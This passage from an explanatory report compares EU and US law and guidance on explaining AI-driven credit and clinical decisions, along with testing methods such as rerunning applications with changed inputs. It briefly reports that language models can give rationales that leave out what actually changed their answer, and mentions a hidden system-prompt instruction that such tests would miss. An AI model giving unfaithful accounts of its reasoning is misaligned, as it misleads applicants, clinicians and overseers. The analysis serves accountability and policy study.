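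Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is outside Chapter III, and its start date is less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) indicates that the amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, the right may already apply. A lender could argue, however, that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

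Technical standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into something measurable. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them, and a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised can presume it meets the corresponding duty. Delays in this work were a main reason for the postponement. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. The most important choice for the evidence in this field will be whether the standard on human oversight requires tests with people or accepts a description of the screen and the training.

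### An explanation of the procedure actually applied

EU data protection law already contains a stronger duty to explain. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, how it had reached this result. The firm gave her a score and said it had weighted certain personal data equally.

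The Austrian court that referred the case said the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good. If so, the explanation described a different procedure from the one that led to the refusal. An Austrian court had found in October 2019 that the firm had not given her a proper explanation, but CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

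The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The firm must explain the result even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

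This requires the explanation to be faithful as well as clear, but the Court did not give CK the means to check that it was faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed disclosing the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation against other cases. The Court did not adopt that list. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled that Austria could not deny access as a general rule where trade secrets were at stake.

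The right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not cover a decision that a loan officer makes for herself after reading an AI recommendation. But the Court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An applicant's claim to an explanation therefore becomes stronger the more the loan officer defers to the system.

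### Whether a language model's explanation could comply

The ruling concerned a scoring system and does not mention language models. Its reasoning suggests that the answer depends on what made the decision.

If a fixed formula scores the applicant and a language model only puts the result into plain English, the lender knows which factors counted and by how much. It can then check the text against the formula and correct any mismatch. Such an explanation could comply even though the model wrote it after the decision.

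If the language model itself read the whole application and recommended rejection, it might respond to the lender's request for a reason with a clear paragraph about income. That paragraph would meet the intelligibility requirement, but without further evidence the lender could not show that it describes what the system actually did. The hint tests showed that a model's account can leave out what changed its answer. Sending the full reasoning trace would not help much, because the trace may omit the same influence and is also the kind of step-by-step description that the Court considered insufficient.

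The lender could do better by following the Court's suggestion about different personal data. It could run the application 20 times with the applicant's real monthly income of €2,000 and 20 times with €2,400. If the model rejects her 18 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would probably have changed the result. This statement is based on how the system behaved, so it does not depend on the model's own explanation.

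The explanation could still be incomplete. The model might also mark down applicants from her district, which a test of income alone would not reveal. Testing each of 30 items in the application separately, with 20 runs per change, would take 600 runs, which software can do. Testing every pair of items would take 8,700 runs. None of these runs would expose an instruction hidden in the system prompt, because the prompt stays the same throughout.

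### A basis that clinicians can review

In the United States, the main document for the clinician's case is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. By law, some decision-support software is not a device at all, provided that it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
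3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what it is for and what inputs it needs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show how its logic applies to the individual patient. The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data and that developers name their sources, for instance by giving the date or version of a guideline. The atorvastatin rationale would not meet this last recommendation because it gave an LDL target without naming a guideline or its date.

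In two of the FDA's examples, software fails the fourth criterion. One tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't give the doctor the full studies or indicate which ones best match her patient. Another suggests follow-up after a mammogram without fully disclosing the inputs it used or the variables that most influenced its suggestions. The second example comes close to requiring that explanations be faithful, but the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should establish which variables influenced a language model's suggestions.

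The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 to replace one from 2022, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main changes:

- The 2022 version required a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.
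- Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify, but the FDA now gives a different reason, which is that a clinician in a hurry may have no time to review the basis.
- The guidance puts more emphasis on showing the most relevant information first and avoiding overload.

The FDA lists software that identifies suitable cholesterol drugs for a patient as an example of a tool that may escape regulation. A tool that names only atorvastatin is a harder case because rosuvastatin might also be appropriate, and Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington also criticises the guidance for omitting AI, which is nearly right, as AI appears only in a list of methods that a developer might describe.

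Software must meet the fourth criterion to avoid regulation as a device. If a drug-choice tool qualifies, its developer does not need FDA clearance, so the agency does not review the tool's accuracy before sale. The clinician's review of the rationale takes the place of outside testing. Yet the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test usability. A tool could therefore qualify even if clinicians adopted most of its wrong answers. In the experiment described earlier, showing physicians the cited source passages did not prevent false reliance.

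The exemption does not cover every use of software in the earlier experiments. Software that assesses photographs of moles fails the first criterion however well it explains its output, and software is a device if its maker intends it to advise patients directly.

### True reasons for refusing credit

American credit law is more explicit about faithfulness. A lender that turns down an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that lowered the score, even when the applicant can't see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan.

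The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Naming only the factor would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires an explanation of the procedure.

Even the true main reasons can depend on the method used to find them. The commentary allows a comparison with either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose a woman's application scores as follows.

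| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 44 | 55 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 14 |

Her largest shortfalls are in income (10 points) and length of residence (7) when she is compared with applicants who just passed, and in payment history (15) and income (13) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that discloses two reasons could lawfully send her either pair. A language model that reads applications doesn't produce points for separate factors, so a lender using one would have to identify the reasons another way, such as by rerunning the application with changes.

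When software leaves an application undecided and a loan officer then rejects it, the stated reasons must come from both stages. If the officer copies the system's rationale into the rejection letter and that rationale omits the factors that led to the system's recommendation, the letter may violate this requirement without the officer knowing.

The CFPB explained what this meant for AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) dealt with complex algorithms, and a second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that pick reasons from a sample checklist. The agency's position was that lenders using a complex model still had to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

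Lenders must still give their actual reasons, and the regulation and its commentary contain no exception for complex models. A copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still includes the instruction that ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

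Another recent change may make true reasons less useful to applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the credit regulation has no longer recognised claims based on a policy's unequal effects. An applicant may learn that she was refused credit because of her length of residence, but if that factor mainly disadvantages one ethnic group, she can no longer challenge it under the regulation on that ground.

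### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, has no power to impose duties on lenders or hospitals, but it draws the distinctions more clearly than the laws do. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out four properties of an explainable system:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
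- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

NIST's second principle, that explanations be understandable, is separate from its third, that they accurately reflect how the system reached its output. This distinction matters most here, because a clear explanation may still be unfaithful. NIST also distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, so a system can accurately explain a wrong answer. None of the four principles requires the system's reasons to be good. The knowledge-limits principle could help readers notice errors, but only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy.

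### The duties compared

The table sets each text against the four candidate requirements introduced at the start.

| Text | Legal force | Stable answer | Sound rationale | Faithful rationale | Looks different when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, at an "appropriate" level | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Same dates | Provider must report accuracy | No | Partly, through information on interpreting output | Only general limitations |
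| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | No | No | No | Partly, through the overseer's ability to spot problems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Starting date open to argument | No | No | Implied | No |
| EU data protection law | Applies now | No | No | Yes | No |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding; interprets a legal exemption | No | Partly, through accepted sources | Partly, through key variables | Partly, through missing data |
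| US credit rules | Apply now | No | No | Yes | No |
| NIST principles | Voluntary | No | No | Yes | Partly, through stated limits |

The last column comes closest to what readers need, but none of these texts requires anyone to measure it. A developer can comply with all of them without knowing whether its system's rationales make people accept more wrong answers.

Law and official guidance also give little attention to soundness. The FDA comes closest by requiring well-accepted sources, but a rationale can cite a real textbook and still support a wrong answer. Two bodies of law firmly require faithfulness, but neither prescribes a test that would work for a language model. The credit commentary's methods require a score for each factor, and the Court left the details to national judges.

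### The dispute over mandatory explanations

The strongest argument for a duty to explain is the Court of Justice's reasoning that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. CK needed an explanation to find out whether the firm had her data right and whether to challenge the refusal. Experiments in which rationales led clinicians to accept wrong advice do not weaken this argument, because CK was not using the explanation to decide whether to follow the system.

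A duty to give true reasons also affects what the lender must do before anyone applies. The lender has to be able to find out why its system rejects people, and in doing so it may discover that the system responds to something it shouldn't. If the lender can't find out, it may have to choose another system. Critics object that this could exclude the most accurate models. That would be a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on the people using the system. As the worked example showed, a clinician can do better with a less accurate system if its errors are easier to spot.

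The case against requiring reasons is much stronger when people read them before deciding. A rule that merely requires reasons rewards fluent text, which a language model can easily produce for any answer, right or wrong. If the system's accuracy is below the break-even point for its readers, compulsory reasons make their decisions worse. They also guarantee a manipulator a place to make an argument, in a format that readers have learned to associate with compliance.

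To address this problem, Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons selectively. Their own data favour showing reasons to everyone, as calculated earlier, and the proposal fits poorly with existing rules. A lender can't withhold true reasons from an applicant just because she might misunderstand them. A developer that hid the basis of a recommendation from its most expert users, who are best able to check it, would probably lose the FDA exemption.

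Changing the timing would cause less conflict. The software could ask the clinician for her own choice before showing its recommendation, and keep the detailed reasons one click away. The FDA guidance seems to allow this, since it recommends putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate. But most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source link, so a clinician might not open the reasons when she needs them.

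Regulators could instead require developers to test rationales on readers. A developer would show two groups of clinicians the same right and wrong recommendations, one group with the rationales and one without, and report how often each group accepted the right ones and the wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations, the developer would need about 390 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group. If every clinician judged ten, that would take at least 39 clinicians per group, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The developer would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model. A regulator would have to select the wrong recommendations used in the test, since a developer could pick ones that are easy to spot.
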